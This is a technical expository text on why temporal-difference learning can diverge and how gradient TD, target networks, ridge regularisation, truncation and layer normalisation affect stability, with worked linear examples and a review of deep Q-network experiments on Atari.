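The function h predicts the TD error, as φᵀz did, and can be a second neural network. If h is linear in the features, the objective is the projected Bellman error. A more flexible h brings the objective closer to the full Bellman error, but h still gives the same output for states that look the same, so the objective remains learnable. Learning becomes a *saddle-point problem*, in which we adjust h to maximize the expression and w to minimize it.

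Elelimy and colleagues extended this objective to the averaged targets of TD(λ) and built two agents on it. One of them, *Gradient PPO*, modifies PPO, a widely used method that trains a policy network alongside a value network. They compared Gradient PPO with PPO on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 30 runs each. Gradient PPO scored clearly higher on Ant and HalfCheetah and about the same on Walker and Hopper. It ran nearly as fast as PPO, and its scores dropped markedly without the penalty on h.

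The comparison doesn't isolate the gradient correction. Elelimy and colleagues tuned Gradient PPO's step sizes and λ for these tasks but ran PPO with its usual settings. As a result, the value network's step size was ten times as large in Gradient PPO as in PPO. PPO also computes its targets once per batch of experience, while Gradient PPO recomputes them after each update because it needs their gradients.

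Their other agent, *QRC(λ)*, is a corrected form of Q-learning that learns from each transition as it arrives and stores none. On the five games of MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, it outperformed both StreamQ, a recent method of the same type, and ordinary Q(λ). The comparison with Q(λ) is more informative because both agents used plain gradient steps with tuned step sizes.

A later result suggests much of this advantage may have come from the choice of step sizes. Elelimy and White (2026), in *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed an optimiser for agents that learn without stored data. It gives each weight its own step size, smaller for weights that have recently had a large effect on the value estimate. They then ran semi-gradient and gradient TD versions of the same agents, again with 30 runs each.

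| Test | Semi-gradient agent | Gradient TD agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven MuJoCo tasks | AC(λ) | ARC(λ) | AC(λ) as good or better on every task |
| Five MinAtar games | Q(λ) | QRC(λ) | Similar overall |

AC(λ) did better with the new optimiser than with plain gradient steps on every MuJoCo task except Hopper, where the results were equal. On Humanoid, it didn't learn at all with plain gradient steps. Elelimy and White suggest that the optimiser helped close the gap between semi-gradient and gradient methods.

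The theory for the deep versions is also incomplete. Elelimy and colleagues note that TDC has no convergence proof in the nonlinear form they use, which omits the second derivatives that Wang and colleagues' proof includes. The benchmarks don't test the guarantee severely. AC(λ) and ARC(λ) learn about the policy they are following, and the Q-learning agents cut off their longer targets whenever they take a non-greedy action. None of these agents learns from data as far off-policy as the data in Baird's star.

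## Target networks: holding the target still

Gradient TD prevents divergence by changing the direction of each update. A *target network* keeps the semi-gradient update but refreshes the target less often. The learner changes its parameters w at every update but computes its targets from an older copy, w̄.

Lee and He describe two common ways to refresh the older copy. The deep Q-network of 2015 copies w into w̄ once every m updates and leaves w̄ alone in between. DDPG, a method for problems with continuous actions such as the force on a robot's joint, instead moves w̄ slightly toward w after each update:

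w̄ ← (1 − β)w̄ + βw

With β = 0.01, the target is roughly an average of the learner's parameters over the last hundred updates.

Between two copies, the learner does gradient descent on the frozen-target loss, which is an ordinary regression problem. With m = 1 this is plain TD, and with unlimited m it is fitted iteration. For linear features, one formula covers every value of m in between.

### What one block of updates does

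Let C = ΦᵀDΦ, the matrix that appeared in the projected Bellman error. While w̄ is frozen, each expected update is

w ← w + α(b + γΦᵀDPΦ w̄ − Cw)

The bottom of the frozen surface is the point where the bracket is zero. If w̄ differs from the TD fixed point by an error e, the bottom differs from it by Fe, where

F = γC⁻¹ΦᵀDPΦ = I − C⁻¹A

One pass of fitted iteration therefore multiplies the error by F. A learner that stops after m updates covers only part of the distance. It starts the block at w̄, so its initial distance from the bottom is e − Fe, and each update multiplies that distance by I − αC. At the end of the block the error is M_m e, with

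M_m = F + (I − αC)^m (I − F)

Setting m = 1 gives I − αA, the matrix of plain TD. If α is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of C, the second term goes to zero as m grows, leaving F. *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives the same formula for Q-learning, where F also depends on which actions are greedy.

The *growth factor* of a block is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of M_m. Over many blocks, errors shrink toward zero if this factor is below 1 and grow from almost every starting point if it is above 1.

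### No period rescues w and 2w

In the w and 2w example with equal updates and γ = 0.9, C is 2.5 and A is −0.2. A complete fit multiplies w by 6γ/5 = 1.08, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy found. With α = 0.1, a block of m updates multiplies it by

1.08 − 0.08 × 0.75^m

This is 1.02 at m = 1 and rises toward 1.08, so the learner diverges for every m.

Longer periods slow the divergence because the learner completes fewer blocks. A thousand expected updates multiply w by about 400 million when m = 1, but only by 2.2 when m = 100. In a short experiment, the second case could easily look stable.

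The same thing happens to any learner with a single weight and a negative A. Its block factor is

1 − (A/C)[1 − (1 − αC)^m]

which is above 1 for every m and every permitted step size. The first update in a block is a plain TD update, which moves w away from the fixed point. Further updates on the same frozen surface only carry w on toward a minimum in that direction.

### Two small private weights

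Now suppose each state also has its own weight, u₁ or u₂, with a small feature value of √0.1 ≈ 0.32. The feature vectors become (1, √0.1, 0) and (2, 0, √0.1), so the estimated values are w + 0.32u₁ and 2w + 0.32u₂. The transitions, rewards, step size and equal sampling stay the same.

Plain TD still diverges, and its errors spiral outward, growing by 0.7% per update. But a complete fit can now match both states exactly to their shared target, which is 0.9 times the old value of state 2. The largest error falls by at least the factor γ on each pass, as it would if the values were stored in a table.

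(With three weights and two states, C has no inverse. The block formula still holds if it tracks the errors in the two values instead of the errors in the weights, with F = γP and ΦΦᵀD in place of C.)

| Target period m | Growth factor per block, one weight | Growth factor per block, three weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.020 | 1.007 |
| 10 | 1.075 | 1.011 |
| 15 | 1.079 | 1.0004 |
| 16 | 1.079 | 0.998 |
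| 100 | 1.080 | 0.809 |
| 1,000 | 1.080 | 0.900 |

The three-weight learner diverges for every period up to 15 and converges for every longer period because its updates close some gaps between predictions and targets much faster than others. The shared weight can close a gap in the proportion 1 to 2, and each update removes 25.5% of it. Closing a gap in the proportion 2 to −1 requires the private weights, and each update removes only 0.5% of it.

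A short block therefore closes only the fast gap, which is all the one-weight learner can do. Once the fast gap has closed, each block multiplies the squared size of the spiralling error by about 1.08 × 0.995^m. The 1.08 comes from fitting the shared weight alone, and 0.995^m is the fraction of the slow gap that remains after m updates. The product falls below 1 when the private weights have closed about 7.5% of the slow gap, which takes 16 updates.

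Very long periods waste updates on a fit that is already good. The error halves about every 5,500 updates with m = 16, every 330 with m = 100 and every 6,600 with m = 1,000.

### When a complete fit overshoots

Freezing the target can also make a stable learner diverge. Suppose the learner values the two states at w and −2w and updates only state 1. The prediction is w and the target is −1.8w. Plain TD with α = 0.1 multiplies w by 0.72 at each update, so w converges quickly to zero. Fitting the frozen target completely before each refresh multiplies w by −1.8 instead, so w changes sign and grows each time.

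Here the block factor is −1.8 + 2.8 × 0.9^m. A period of m = 4 is nearly ideal and leaves less than 4% of the error after each block. The factor is −0.92 at m = 11 and −1.01 at m = 12, so all periods of 12 or more diverge. Soft averaging avoids this divergence because it moves the target only part of the way toward the overshooting fit. In this example it converges for every β from just above 0 up to 1.

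A long target period therefore helps only if fitted iteration converges. Intermediate periods can behave differently from both extremes. If the same learner uses a large step size, α = 1.9, plain TD and complete fitting both diverge, but periods of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 converge. At this step size, each update overshoots the minimum of the frozen loss surface, and an even number of updates happens to leave w on the side that favors convergence.

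### Q-learning and switching matrices

In Q-learning, the maximum in the target selects different actions as the weights change, so F changes from block to block. Two matrices that each shrink errors when applied repeatedly can still enlarge them when they alternate, so checking the eigenvalues of each matrix separately does not show that the errors will shrink.

Lee uses the *joint spectral radius*, the fastest long-run growth rate per step that any sequence of matrices from a given set can produce. Here the set contains one fitted-iteration matrix for each deterministic policy. If its joint spectral radius is below 1, linear Q-learning converges from every starting point whenever the targets stay frozen for enough steps between updates. It converges to the exact solution of the projected Bellman equation, with no error from a penalty or a cap.

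The theorem requires linearly independent features, data that include every action in every state, and a step size within the limit given above. It covers expected updates, and Lee outlines how to add sampling noise. It gives no value for "sufficiently long". In the three-weight example, that length depends on the direction in which the fit converges most slowly.

Lee distinguishes four cases, according to whether the joint spectral radius is below 1 for plain Q-learning, for fitted iteration, for both or for neither. With short periods between target updates, the learner behaves like plain Q-learning, and with long ones it behaves like fitted iteration. Even when the radius is below 1 for both, it may be 1 or more for some period in between. A value above 1 doesn't prove that a particular learner diverges, because its sequence of greedy policies may never include the worst one.

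Soft averaging likewise converges for every sufficiently small positive β if fitted iteration passes the test. At β = 0 the target never moves, so the learner fits one fixed target and stops. In the three-weight example, soft averaging after each update converges for β below about 0.079, which corresponds to a memory of about 13 updates.

*Geometrically Averaged Hard Target Updates for Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026), a follow-up, replaces the single period with a weighted average of the block maps for all periods. The weight on period m is (1 − λ)λ^(m−1), so raising λ from 0 toward 1 moves the method continuously from plain Q-learning to fitted iteration. For the three-weight learner, an average period of about 12.5 is enough.

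### Baird's star with a frozen target

Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, tested periodic copying on Baird's star with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. Learning diverged with copying periods of 1, 5 and 10, though more slowly at 5 and 10 than at 1. It converged with periods of 500 or more.

The block map explains the difference between those results. Eight weights can reproduce any seven values, so complete fitting works as it does in a table and multiplies the worst error by 0.99. But each update closes only 1.9% of the distance to the target along the fast direction, which the shared weight dominates, and 0.29% along the slow one. For expected updates on the textbook version of the star, the growth factor falls below 1 at m = 77.

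With m = 500, the target network halves the slowest error about every 30,000 updates, while residual gradient needs 2.9 million on the same problem. Both methods are stable, but residual gradient is slower because, unlike the target network, it squares the small factor 1 − γ. However, the target network needs a sufficiently long period, a requirement residual gradient doesn't have.

### Why small steps remove the benefit

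Fellows and colleagues treat a whole block as a single update to w̄. On this view, the algorithm optimises w̄, and w is a working variable that it overwrites in each block. They call the procedure *partially fitted policy evaluation*.

Their analysis shows that a fixed target period gives no extra stability if the step size shrinks to zero. For small α, the block map is approximately

M_m ≈ I − mαA

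which is a single TD update with step size mα. The surface hardly has time to guide w anywhere before the next copy. If plain TD diverges because A has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, so does the learner with the frozen target.

With the three-weight learner, cutting α from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the shortest stable period from 16 to 151, because the learner still has to close about the same fraction of the slow gap and each update closes only about a tenth as much of it.

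Fellows and colleagues show that, under their conditions and with a constant step size, the expected error shrinks geometrically until it reaches a level set by the step size and the variance of the updates. They propose holding the step size constant until progress stops, then reducing it and repeating. The three-weight example suggests lengthening the target period whenever the step size falls.

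They also give a formula for a sufficient period, based on the shrinkage from a complete fit, the size of the plain TD map and the smallest curvature of the frozen surface. In one of their illustrations, a complete fit leaves at most 0.85 of the error, one plain TD update can multiply the error by up to 1.5, and α is 0.1. The formula then gives 28 updates per block if the smallest curvature is 1, and 275 if it is 0.1.

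The result applies to neural networks and off-policy data, but only while the learner stays in a region where the loss with the target frozen curves upward and fitting that target completely shrinks errors. This restriction matters in practice for some approximators, such as the spiral approximator, where fitting by gradient descent leads outward.

### A penalty that leaves TD unchanged

Fellows and colleagues propose a regulariser to meet the fitting condition. It includes a penalty on the difference between w and w̄ and vanishes when the two are equal, so it doesn't change the TD fixed points. They prove that its two constants can always be set so that the map for a complete fit shrinks errors, and conclude that suitable regularisation and period break the deadly triad.

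The w and 2w example is a counterexample to the broad reading of that conclusion. Let H be the curvature of the regularised surface. With γ = 0.9, the solution of the regularised problem is

w = (1 + 0.2/H) w̄

for every choice of the two constants. If H is positive, the solution is further from zero than w̄ was. The factor is smaller than 1 in size only when H is below −0.1, but then the solution is a maximum of the surface, and gradient descent runs away from it. The map for a complete fit shrinks errors, yet the learner can't carry out the fit. The convergence theorem requires positive curvature as well, so the theorem stands, but no setting meets both requirements here.

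When the learner has one weight, any regulariser that vanishes at w = w̄ faces the same obstacle. It leaves the first update of each block unchanged, and that update already moves the weight in the wrong direction.

### Ridge regularisation and a slow target

A penalty on the size of w, known as *ridge regularisation*, does change that first update. In the w and 2w example, a penalty of strength η changes the complete fit from 1.08w̄ to

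w = 2.7w̄ / (2.5 + η)

so fitted iteration converges if η is above 0.2. The convergence proof by Zhang and colleagues relies on a penalty of this kind.

Their algorithm uses soft averaging with two shrinking step sizes. Like gradient TD, it is a two-timescale method, with w as the fast variable and w̄ as the slow one. Because β shrinks faster than α, the effect is similar to lengthening the target period during training, so the negative result for a fixed period doesn't apply.

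The algorithm also uses two *projections*, which shorten a parameter vector that is too long. One limits w before it enters the average, and the other limits w̄ afterwards. The first projection guarantees that w̄ changes slowly. If the limit on w̄ is slightly larger than the limit on w, the first projection also prevents w̄ from being held permanently at its limit. Zhang and colleagues expect the limits to be so large in practice that they rarely apply.

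The weight vector w converges with probability one to the regularised fixed point, the solution of (A + ηI)w = b. The computation per step grows only linearly with the number of features, unlike in LSTD. Zhang and colleagues extend the method to linear Q-learning with a changing behaviour policy.

The theorem also limits the size of the features relative to the penalty. For the features 1 and 2, it requires η above about 2, ten times what the example needs. Scaling the features down meets the limit, but the same penalty then has a larger effect on the values.

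### Stable but worse than zero

Convergence with a penalty doesn't guarantee a useful answer. Suppose the w and 2w environment gives a reward of −0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2. The true values are then 1 and 2, so w = 1 is exactly right. The regularised solution is

w = −0.2 / (η − 0.2)

The learner is stable only when the penalty η is above 0.2, and every such η makes w negative. At η = 0.3, w is −2, and at η = 2 it is about −0.1. Larger penalties bring w closer to zero but never above it, so a constant estimate of zero would always be more accurate.

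In *The Pitfalls of Regularization in Off-Policy TD Learning*, Manek and Kolter study this problem in a three-state chain with γ = 0.99. They call a solution *vacuous* if its error is at least as large as that of estimating zero everywhere. For some sampling frequencies, the solution is vacuous with any penalty or with none, even though the features can represent the true values almost exactly.

They also show that a small penalty can make the error much larger. In ordinary regression, a penalty shrinks the weights, but off-policy, A can have a negative eigenvalue, and adding η may bring it close to zero. When the three states supply 5%, 5% and 90% of the data, this happens at η = 0.0634, and the solution becomes arbitrarily large near that value. People commonly choose η above all such points, but in another of their examples, this precaution rules out every useful solution.

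Manek and Kolter then evaluate Zhang and colleagues' error bound on their own chain. The bound is correct, but they estimate that it allows an error about 2,000 times as large as the error from estimating zero. On another example, the ratio is 8. The right penalty also depends on the sampling frequencies, so one that works early in training may fail once the data change. Manek and Kolter find similar errors in a neural network trained on a nine-state version of the chain.

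### Caps and extra features

Another way to control the estimates is *truncation*, which replaces any value beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. According to Lee, Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 that combining truncation with a target network gives a finite-sample guarantee for linear Q-learning, up to an error that depends on the approximator.

Truncation bounds the estimates but doesn't necessarily correct them. Suppose the original learner, which values the two states at w and 2w and receives zero rewards, caps the values in its targets at 10. Once the estimate for state 2 exceeds 10, both targets are 9. The best fit to them is w = 5.4, which values the states at 5.4 and 10.8. Since 10.8 is still above the cap, the targets stay the same and the learner stops there, even though both true values are zero.

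Che and colleagues' 2024 result, which Lee also summarises, combines a target network with *over-parameterisation* (using more features than the data need). It mainly concerns value estimation and requires further structural assumptions. The three-weight learner and Baird's star show why the combination can work. If the features can match any list of targets, a complete fit reproduces the Bellman operator exactly, which shrinks the worst error whatever the sampling frequencies are. Extra features without a target network aren't enough, since plain TD diverges in both examples.

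The data must also include the states that the targets refer to. If the three-weight learner never updates state 2, a complete fit matches the target for state 1, but the change in w also raises the value of state 2. With no data to correct that value, the next target is higher, and each complete fit multiplies the errors by about 1.64.

### How often to copy

Where plain TD already converges, freezing the target usually costs time. For a table that updates every entry at each step, Lee's analysis gives a growth factor per block of

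γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)^m

Let m be the number of updates between refreshes of the target network. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the share of the slowest-decaying error that remains after a hundred expected updates is 37% at m = 1, 51% at m = 10 and 90% at m = 100. At m = 100, all hundred updates move toward the same target, which is still far from the true values.

With sampled data, longer blocks also average out noise. Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, study this trade-off for a table. If Eₙ is the worst error after n copies and ηₙ is the expected error in fitting the next target, then the expected next error is at most

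γEₙ + ηₙ

Early in training, Eₙ is large, so a rough fit is enough to make progress. Later, the same fitting error would dominate, so the learner needs longer blocks to reduce it.

The best schedule in the analysis multiplies the period by γ^(−2/3) after each copy. At γ = 0.9 the period grows by 7.3% each time and doubles about every ten copies, while at γ = 0.99 doubling takes about a hundred. With this schedule, the bound on the number of samples needed to reach an expected worst error of ε grows as 1/ε². With the best constant period, the bound has an extra factor that grows with log(1/ε).

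Weissmann and colleagues illustrate the theory with a small grid world and Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. When the period was constant, runs with short periods sometimes failed entirely, runs with medium periods learned quickly and then stopped improving, and runs with long periods learned slowly but succeeded. Increasing the period during training helped runs that started with short periods and didn't harm those that started with long ones. The Lunar Lander agent used a neural network, which the theorem doesn't cover.

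In September 2026, van der Werf and colleagues published a contraction framework that treats speed and final accuracy separately. Their bound on the remaining noise doesn't depend on the target period. In simulations of a two-state problem with periods of 1, 2, 3 and 5, longer periods reduced the error more per copy but slightly less per sample.

The paper's condition for convergence doesn't depend on the period either. The condition is L < 1 − q, where one update shrinks parameter differences by a factor q and moving the target by one unit moves the result by at most L. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the period can still affect stability. For the three-weight learner, 1 − q is 0.005 and L is about 0.31, so the condition fails at every period m, but the learner converges when m is at least 16. The paper notes that its result doesn't rule out stabilisation by longer periods.

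### The same destination

For linear features, a target network can change whether the learner converges and how fast, but not the point it converges to. The block formula gives

I − M_m = [I − (I − αC)^m] C⁻¹A

For a permitted step size, the matrix in front of A is invertible, so M_m leaves an error unchanged only if A maps it to zero. The learner can therefore stop only where plain TD would. Lee and He prove that soft averaging with on-policy data converges to this point with probability one, even when w and w̄ learn on the same timescale. In their simulations, the target-based methods started more slowly than plain TD but ended with smaller errors and less variance.

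In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) makes the same point about the economic models described earlier. If the learner fits each frozen target completely, semi-gradient TD becomes fitted iteration. If it converges, the limit is still the solution of the projected Bellman equation. That solution equals the true value function only under further conditions, such as features that can represent the true values. With a nonlinear approximator, the frozen loss may have several minima, so even a complete fit doesn't define a single next step.

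Kolter's two-state example shows that a learner can converge to a poor solution. When 71.1% of the updates go to state 1, A is barely positive and the TD fixed point is 10.5, while the best weight is about 1. A learner with a target network also converges to 10.5, and even fitting a frozen target completely removes only about 0.002% of the remaining error. At 71.2%, A is negative, and because the learner has only one weight, no target period makes it converge.

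## Deep Q-networks on Atari: how often values run away

A deep Q-network has all three parts of the deadly triad. Its data are especially off-policy because they come from a *replay buffer*, a store of transitions that earlier versions of the agent collected. The 2015 agent still learned to play many Atari games. In 2018 van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often the values of such agents run away. Their agents are weak by current standards, but the study is still a useful baseline because they varied each part of the triad separately.

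### 57 games and 336 settings

The study trained variants of the deep Q-network on 57 Atari games and varied four things:

- the target, which the agents computed in one of four ways;
- the number of rewards before bootstrapping, which was 1, 3 or 10;
- the network, which came in four sizes, with 64 to 512 units in its last hidden layer;
- the replay, which was either uniform or *prioritized*, meaning that the agent sampled transitions with large TD errors more often.

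The study tested prioritized replay at three strengths, each with and without weights that partly correct for the uneven sampling. With uniform replay, that makes seven kinds of replay and 336 settings in all. The study ran each setting three times on every game, training 57,456 agents for about 20 million frames each.

The agents clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. Van Hasselt and colleagues call it *soft divergence* when an estimate exceeds this bound, whether or not it later recovers. The threshold is lenient, because the values an agent can realistically attain are usually much smaller.

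Across all settings, 61% of the runs with the plain Q-learning target showed soft divergence. The rate depended strongly on the other choices.

| Change to a Q-learning agent | Share of runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|
| From one-step to ten-step targets | 94% → 21% |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% |
| From weaker to stronger prioritization | 52% → 77% |

The effects of longer targets and prioritization match the linear examples, where bootstrapping later and sampling closer to the on-policy frequencies both helped. The effect of network size surprised Van Hasselt and colleagues, who had expected larger networks to behave more like a table and diverge less.

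### A maximum over noisy estimates

Another source of inflated values in Q-learning is that its target uses the highest estimate, whose error tends to be positive. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 three times out of four, so it averages 10.5.

Bootstrapping passes this overestimation on to earlier states. If every target contains the same excess of 0.5 before discounting and γ is 0.99, the values end up too high by 0.99 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 49.5. This can happen even when the values are stored in a table, without the feedback that makes w grow in the w and 2w example.

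*Double Q-learning* chooses the action with one set of estimates and takes its value from another. If their errors are independent, the average in the example is 10, which is correct. Deep agents usually use the target network as the second set. It is an old copy of the learner, so its errors are only partly independent, and using it also holds the target still. Van Hasselt and colleagues added an inverse version to separate these two effects. It chooses the action with the old copy and takes its value from the current network.

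| Method | Network that chooses the action | Network that supplies the value | Runs with soft divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Old copy | Current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Old copy | Old copy | Below 33% |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Old copy | About 10% |

Inverse double Q-learning, which reduces overestimation without freezing the value in the target, nearly halved the rate of runaway values. Taking the value from the old copy of the network lowered the rate further. The agents refreshed this copy every 2,500 steps and learned on every fourth step, so the copy stayed fixed for 625 updates at a time. Some instability remained, and stronger prioritization raised the rate for double Q-learning from 2% to 23%.

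### Why the values came back

No run produced an infinite or undefined value. In many runs the estimates rose above a million and then fell back below 100.

The optimizer explains part of this. All the agents used *Adam*, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so each update moves a weight by roughly the step size, here 0.0001, however large the TD error is. A run made about 1.2 million updates, so no weight could move by more than a few hundred. In the w and 2w example, w would grow by a roughly constant amount per update under Adam, instead of exponentially. A network with several layers multiplies its weights together, so its values can still reach the millions. But the absence of infinite values is weaker evidence that Q-learning is stable than it would be with plain gradient steps.

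Adam doesn't explain why the values fell again. For that, van Hasselt and colleagues point to their two-parameter example, with values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), which recovers in the same way. With equal updates and γ = 0.9, small steps follow

dw/dt = w(0.2 + 0.15u − 0.1u²)

du/dt = w²(0.3 − 0.1u)

The second equation contains w², so u hardly changes while the values are small. Once the values are large, u rises quickly and reverses the growth of w.

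The peak hardly depends on the starting value of w when that value is small. When w starts at 0.001, the estimate for state 2 rises from 0.002 to nearly 10, which is almost 5,000 times its initial size and almost as high as when w starts at 1.

The Atari runs show the same rise and fall on a larger scale. We are less sure that the cause is the same, because the study tracked the size of the values but not how the networks' features changed.

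### High values and low scores

Settings with soft divergence usually scored worse. Ten-step targets led to fewer impossible values and better play, while heavy prioritization had the opposite effect on both.

The largest networks produced the most impossible values under Q-learning, but the best scores also came from large networks. Some Q-learning agents with values around 1,000 still played reasonably well. The greedy policy depends only on how the actions rank, so adding 900 to the value of every action in a state wouldn't change what the agent does there.

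The best single setting combined ten-step targets, a large network and uniform replay with the plain Q-learning target, the least stable of the four. So although high values correlate with low scores, they may not cause them. One-step targets, for example, also spread rewards to earlier states more slowly, which could lower scores after only 20 million frames.

### How far an update spills over

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, looked for a condition that rules out divergence. They followed the values instead of the weights. For a small step, the expected update changes the values by

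Q ← Q + αKD(TQ − Q)

K is the tangent kernel, D holds the sampling frequencies and T is the Bellman operator for Q-learning. K comes from the approximator, D from the data and TQ from bootstrapping, so each part of the triad has its own factor.

Let i and j stand for state-action pairs, so that Kᵢⱼ measures how much an update to pair j spills over into the value of pair i. Now compare two value functions, and let Δ be the largest difference between them. At the pair where they differ most, that pair's own updates reduce the difference by at least

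α(1 − γ) Kᵢᵢ ρᵢ Δ

where ρᵢ is the pair's share of the data, because the two targets differ by at most γΔ. An update to another pair can increase the difference by at most α(1 + γ)|Kᵢⱼ|ρⱼΔ. The factor is 1 + γ because the prediction and the target there may differ in opposite directions. If steps are small enough not to overshoot, the update is a contraction when, for every i,

(1 + γ) Σ |Kᵢⱼ| ρⱼ < (1 − γ) Kᵢᵢ ρᵢ

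with the sum running over all the other pairs.

The total spillover into a pair must be less than 1/19 of the effect of its own updates at γ = 0.9, and less than 1/199 at γ = 0.99. A table has no spillover, so it always meets this condition. In the w and 2w example with equal sampling, the spillover into state 1 is twice the effect of its own updates.

Achiam and colleagues call the condition extremely restrictive, and the networks people use are unlikely to meet it. It is also sufficient but not necessary, since on-policy linear TD converges with any amount of spillover. The condition can't prove that the Atari agents were safe from divergence, but it suggests why they often avoided it. A network with many weights can change its value for one screen without changing every other value in a fixed proportion, so it falls somewhere between a table and the one-weight learner.

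A network's spillover also changes as it learns. In the two-parameter example, an update to state 1 at first moves state 2's value twice as far as state 1's. By the time w peaks, the ratio has fallen to 1.2.

Achiam and colleagues list four ways an update can fail to contract. The step can be too large for the linear approximation to hold, or it can be small enough for the approximation but still overshoot. Spillover can be too strong. The data can also omit some pairs, whose values then change only through spillover. The last two can reinforce each other. If spillover raises the value of a missing pair, the targets computed from that value rise too, and fitting them may raise it again.

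They also measured K in untrained networks, using 1,000 state-action pairs from each of three simulated robots. Wider networks had larger diagonal entries, so the same step size changed their values more. Relative to the diagonal, spillover increased with depth but had no clear relation to width. The four Atari networks of 2018 differed in width but not depth. The wider ones may have taken larger effective steps without less relative spillover, although Adam and the convolutional layers make the comparison uncertain.

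Their own agent, *PreQN*, cancels the spillover within each batch. It solves KZ = δ, where δ holds the batch's TD errors, and uses Z in place of δ in the update. Each sampled value then moves, to first order, in proportion to its own TD error. PreQN uses no target network and no Adam. On five simulated robot tasks with seven runs each, it compared well with TD3 and SAC, two established methods for continuous actions, but ran much more slowly than SAC.

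PreQN still diverged occasionally with ReLU units, and did better with sine units, which have less spillover. TD3's values also moved more accurately toward their targets with sine units, but its scores were generally lower. TD3's settings had been tuned for ReLU, so the test doesn't show whether the loss of generalization caused the lower scores.

### Two TD errors that come apart

Spillover also makes the TD error ambiguous. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) compares two definitions. The *explicit* TD error is the target minus the prediction, as in the rest of the theory here. The *implicit* TD error is the change an update makes to the prediction, divided by the step size.

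In a table, the implicit and explicit errors are equal. With linear features and an update from a single transition, the implicit error is the explicit error times |φ|², which is the state-action pair's diagonal entry in K. In a batch, the implicit error also includes spillover from the other transitions.

The w and 2w example shows how much explicit and implicit errors can differ. At w = 10 and γ = 0.9, the explicit errors are 8 in state 1 and −2 in state 2. A batch containing both states raises w by 2α, which raises the two predictions by 2α and 4α. Dividing by α gives implicit errors of 2 and 4. The update raises state 2's estimate even though it is already above its target.

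Both pairs of errors happen to average 3, so the batch averages that Rojas and Lee compare would be equal here. This is a counterexample to one of their lemmas, under which the averages for a linear learner are equal only if learning has converged or each feature vector has an average inner product of 1 with those in the batch.

In their experiments, the averages differed. On the Atari game Breakout, the gap was larger for a network with 6.7 million parameters than for one with 0.4 million, and it shrank as learning progressed. On a pendulum task, the gap was larger for a network with two hidden layers than for a linear learner.

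Rojas and Lee attribute the larger gaps to greater nonlinearity, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. The two Breakout networks have the same number of layers, and only the nonlinear pendulum agent learned from batches. The length of the feature vectors and the spillover within a batch could account for part of the difference.

The distinction matters most when an agent uses the TD error for something besides training its values. *Average-reward* methods subtract an estimate R̄ of the average reward per step from each reward, and some of them update it by

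R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

where η is a constant. In a table, the αδ terms add up to the total change in the values, so R̄ can run away only if the values do. Explicit errors in a deep network break this link. On Breakout, they could make R̄ diverge, while implicit errors kept it more stable. The implicit version also learned faster early in training.

For A2C, a method that uses the TD error to train a separate policy network, the implicit error gave only a slight improvement on one simulated robot. A2C already worked well with explicit errors, so a gap between the two definitions of the TD error doesn't necessarily make learning unstable.

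### Many updates on little data

The problem of missing actions is clear when an agent makes many updates for each step of experience. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* using SAC, an agent that has a slowly averaged target network and takes the smaller of two value estimates to counter overestimation.

In one experiment, SAC made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates on the same 1,000 random transitions from a task in which a simulated finger spins an object. The values ran away despite both safeguards, even for the recorded state-action pairs, and longer training made this worse. When data collection resumed, the agents could often learn again, but many first needed a long time to unlearn the inflated values.

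An earlier explanation held that such agents overfit their first experiences. Hussing and colleagues object that an overfitted network should at least give correct values on the data it has seen. They suspected that the problem started with actions absent from the data, so they added a loss that kept the policy close to the recorded actions. The values still grew, but much less. The three-weight learner that never updates state 2 fails in a similar way, because its targets depend on a value that it never corrects from data.

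Adam may make this failure worse. It kept the weights in the 2018 study from growing exponentially, but its momentum keeps pushing weights in the direction of recent gradients. Hussing and colleagues found preliminary evidence that Adam's running estimate of squared gradients also contributes.

Values also ran away in ordinary training, outside this artificial test. With 32 updates per step on a simulated running humanoid, this happened later in training as well as near the start.

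Their remedy divides the feature vector that enters the last layer by its length, so the earlier layers determine only its direction and the last layer sets the scale of the values. This completely prevented the runaway growth in the test with 1,000 transitions. On a suite of robot tasks with ten runs each, normalized agents making 8 updates per step matched the average score of ordinary agents that made 32 updates per step and periodically reset their networks.

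Increasing the number of updates from 8 to 32 slightly lowered the normalized agents' scores. Resetting only the policy network reversed much of this drop, so runaway values were not the only problem.

### What normalization guarantees

Hussing and colleagues support their method with experiments. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves a convergence theorem for a related method, *LayerNorm*, which subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. With the scaling in the theorem, the resulting feature vector has length at most 1.

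The condition to check in the proof is that the Jacobian of the expected update is negative definite. For linear features, this means that the symmetric part of A is positive definite. In a network, the Jacobian has two parts. One comes from the network's curvature, and with LayerNorm it shrinks in proportion to 1/√k as the width k grows.

The other part is present in linear TD too. Change the last layer's weights by a vector of length 1, and let a be the resulting change in the prediction and b the change in the next state's value. Each transition then contributes

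γab − a² = γ²b²/4 − (a − γb/2)²

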